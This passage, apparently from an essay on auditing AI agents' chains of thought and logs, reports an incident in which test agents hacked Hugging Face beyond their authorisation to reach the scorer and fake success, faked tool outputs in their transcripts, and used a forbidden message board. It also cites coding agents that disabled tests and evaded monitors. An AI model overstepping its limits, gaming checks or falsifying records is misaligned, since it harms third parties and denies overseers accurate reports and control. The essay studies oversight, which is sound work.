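| Seller or other third party | The messages it receives |
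| Outside evaluator | Whatever the developer agrees to show |
| Regulator | Published safety documents and reports of certain incidents |

*Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025) complained that users of OpenAI's o3 tended to get only a "sanitized summary" of its reasoning. A summary can leave out what a monitor needs. For example, the summary "Compared rival offers and decided to press for a lower price" fairly describes the purchasing agent's reasoning in both run A and run B, even though the agent invented the rival's offer in run B.

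The developer can run a monitor on the full text. According to AEI's *Reading the Mind of the Machine* (2025), OpenAI was the first leading developer to say explicitly that it did this in production, to detect deception and harmful intent in GPT-5. But the developer chooses what its monitor looks for, which may not include haggling tricks. As a compromise, the developer could check the text against norms the firm supplies and return only the verdicts, which the firm would have to take on trust.

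Developers have commercial and security reasons for keeping their models' reasoning private. Competitors could train their own models on it, and it may contain users' confidential material or details that would help an attacker. In a January 2026 issue brief on monitoring chains of thought, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, declined to recommend publishing them because outside pressure might lead developers to "sanitize" what their models write. This is a reasonable argument against publication, but it hardly applies to a confidential auditor, who wants accurate reasoning even if it looks bad.

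*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) accepts that many safety details are legitimately confidential and concludes that outside experts need secure access to them. Evaluators also have secrets, such as test questions that would be useless if the developer trained on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) therefore looks at cryptographic and hardware methods for protecting both sides.

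### What reasoning revealed about motive

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research work on its premises for six days. For the resulting report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts with full chains of thought and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted to a message board they weren't supposed to have.

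The Decoder had earlier reported OpenAI's account that the agents wanted to steal solutions to the test. The agents' reasoning suggested a somewhat different motive. METR had a language model classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing more than one reason per agent.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the program that scored the test, or access to it | 97 |
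| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| Assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program the agent had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30 mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. Many already believed that their task was impossible and wanted to make a fake success look real. A log of actions would have recorded agents searching private datasets, which fits either motive. The difference matters for prevention because protecting the answers better would not have removed the more common motive.

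The reasoning also showed that many agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another accepted that the attack was out of scope but continued because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. In the samples METR checked, no agent had concluded that the hacking was an intended part of the task. At least one agent recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part.

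These findings are less certain than they appear in the table. METR had no time to check the classifications in detail, and the model that made them, GPT-5.6 Sol, also accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. When one agent gave a malicious code change a harmless description, Sol's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR noticed no outright lies in Sol's analysis but was not confident that it would have caught them.

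An agent's stated reason may also not be why it acted. An investigator could test this by rerunning the model without the supposed motive, for example by telling it exactly how the scorer works, and seeing whether it still joins the attack. METR couldn't do this because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main model involved. Activations might have provided separate evidence, but *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) found no mention of them in either METR's report or OpenAI's. The agreed scope also excluded how the behaviour arose in training and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

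### Whether the log can be trusted

Anyone outside the developer has to trust that a log is complete, unaltered and from the model in use.

METR could partly check whether the transcripts were complete by comparing them with a separate record, the board. It picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that posted each one. From this it estimated that the transcripts covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Most transcripts were missing small pieces, partly because the agents' software environments had reset.

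The developer's selection of logs also affects what an outsider concludes. OpenAI chose the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, so an outsider who saw only those could easily overestimate how many agents took part. After METR asked for more, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts that it had found by searching for any use of the board. These overlapped with the first set.

The agents were the main threat to the log's accuracy. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that agents had faked. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". The fakes METR found were all small, obvious experiments, but it couldn't rule out more convincing ones. The agents showed little interest in changing their chains of thought, apparently because they didn't expect the scorer to read them. METR suggests this may be because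 OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. The evidence about motive therefore came from the chains of thought, the part of the record that the agents had least reason to falsify. Agents that expected someone to judge their reasoning might be more careful about what they wrote there.

A standard way to make later changes detectable is a hash chain. A hash function H turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a second text with the same one. The logger gives each record rᵢ a fingerprint that also depends on the previous fingerprint:

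hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ)

If someone edits record 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every later one. If the developer sends the newest fingerprint to an auditor every hour and later rewrites an earlier hour, the auditor will notice when comparing the logs. But the chain protects only what the logger wrote down. A tool result that was faked before it was logged still gets a valid fingerprint, and a run that nobody logged leaves no gap. The logger therefore has to be out of the agent's reach, like the guards in Schneider's theory. Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, argues that developers should treat transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and the systems that record them as security-critical infrastructure.

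Outsiders mostly have to take the developer's word that a log comes from the model in use. When METR evaluated GPT-5, it asked OpenAI to answer an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. A developer could provide stronger evidence by publishing a fingerprint of the model's weights and having secure hardware confirm which weights produced each log.

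The public also has to trust the investigators. OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report and allowed it to quote at most thirty snippets of reasoning verbatim. METR says that, except where noted, the redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions. It also admits considering whether a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and says this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its findings.

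### What developers promise and what laws require

The Frontier Model Forum's brief recommends that developers publish tests of monitorability, avoid training reasoning to "look nice", prefer designs that need written reasoning for long chains of thought, and count a loss of monitorability as a drawback when choosing how to build a model. It qualifies the advice on training and design with "all else equal", and says other considerations may override several of its recommendations. The recommendations are also voluntary, and eight months after the brief, OpenAI released the less monitorable GPT-6 Astra.

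Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that leading developers promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, had argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checking a finished model shortly before release is too late. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument, since the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release.

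Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six of its staff would work inside OpenAI for four months, studying, among other questions, whether anyone could detect reasoning about subverting the developer's controls. Their access is limited, but they may publicly explain the limits. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes OpenAI's agreements with Apollo and three other assessors, but notes that they do not provide the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

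Three days after Apollo's announcement, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, proposed six claims about monitoring for such evaluators to test. They include:

- **Coverage:** Monitors watch every place where the developer uses its agents internally.
- **Capability:** The monitors would detect an agent that set up an unauthorised deployment inside the company.
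- **Trust:** The monitors themselves are trusted.

OpenAI would have failed the coverage test in July. Henry quotes the company as saying that its current chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in if it had been running. METR's reliance on Sol shows why trust also needs to be tested.

American state law requires less. LaRoche (2026) explains in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report certain safety incidents. The largest developers must also publish their safety frameworks, and Illinois adds an annual independent audit. LaRoche criticizes the laws for not specifying what investigation must follow an incident or what evidence the developer must keep. A developer might therefore report an incident on time but have no record of the agent's reasoning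 to show an investigator. A developer that expects its logs to be used in court also has a motive to keep fewer of them, which is a good argument for a legal duty to retain them.

O'Keefe and Winter (2026), in *Suspicious Minds*, argue that AI which nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that AI must not become harder to scrutinize as it becomes more capable. Legal practice supports their argument. *Mens ReAI?* notes that courts almost never measure a person's mental state directly and rely on outward evidence such as writing and speech. An agent's written reasoning can serve as similar evidence. Without it, a court might have only the message about the rival's offer, which is the same in runs A and B.

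### Judging acts, blocking them and punishing thoughts

The Roman jurist Ulpian wrote that nobody is punished for a thought. Modern criminal law generally requires both a wrongful act and a culpable state of mind, according to an explainer from Just Security. A natural objection, then, is that overseers should sanction what agents do and leave their thoughts alone. The strength of this objection depends on what the overseer does with evidence of those thoughts.

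Using internal evidence to judge an act is consistent with Ulpian's principle, because the agent has already acted. The evidence can clear an agent as well as convict it. In run A, the log shows that the purchasing agent told the truth as it knew it. Internal evidence can also show whether a violation was deliberate. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of evading monitors and of misrepresenting success, each in about 2% of sessions. Some agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable a test, then quietly did so. Repeating the rule to such an agent would probably achieve little, since it already knew it. The main argument against this use is that the evidence may be wrong. An overseer should be slow to excuse a harmful act because the reasoning sounds innocent, particularly if the agent could have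 expected someone to read it.

Blocking an act for the intent behind it is more contentious because the agent hasn't yet done anything wrong. In *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Delaney, Guest and Araujo describe intervening when a model's reasoning expresses a concerning intention. Prevention may be the only useful response if the harm can't be undone, and an agent loses much less by having a message held than a person does by being locked up. When the monitor is mistaken, the agent's owner bears the consequences.

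Agents also abandon some of their plans. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent suggested to the others that it email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering. A guard that stopped the run at the first mention of the email would have done so over a plan the agents went on to reject. A guard should usually wait until an agent tries to carry out a plan, as long as it can still stop the action then.

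Penalising an agent for a thought it didn't act on is the hardest use of its internal state to defend. Suppose the purchasing agent writes, "I could say a rival offered 90, but that would be a lie, so I'll ask for a discount." Penalising the agent for considering the lie would punish it for correctly applying the norm against lying. In training, the penalty could also teach the agent to stop writing such thoughts down.

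One reason not to punish people for their thoughts is that nobody can prove what they were, but this reason is weaker for an agent whose reasoning is on record. Norms of rationality also apply to thoughts themselves. But an overseer can respond to a thought without penalising it. If a firm's negotiating agent believes both that a rival offered 90 and that no rival did, the firm can have it reread the emails. If an update raises the share of negotiations in which the agent considers lying from 1% to 20%, the firm has good reason to test the new version and check its messages more strictly, even if it hasn't yet told a lie.
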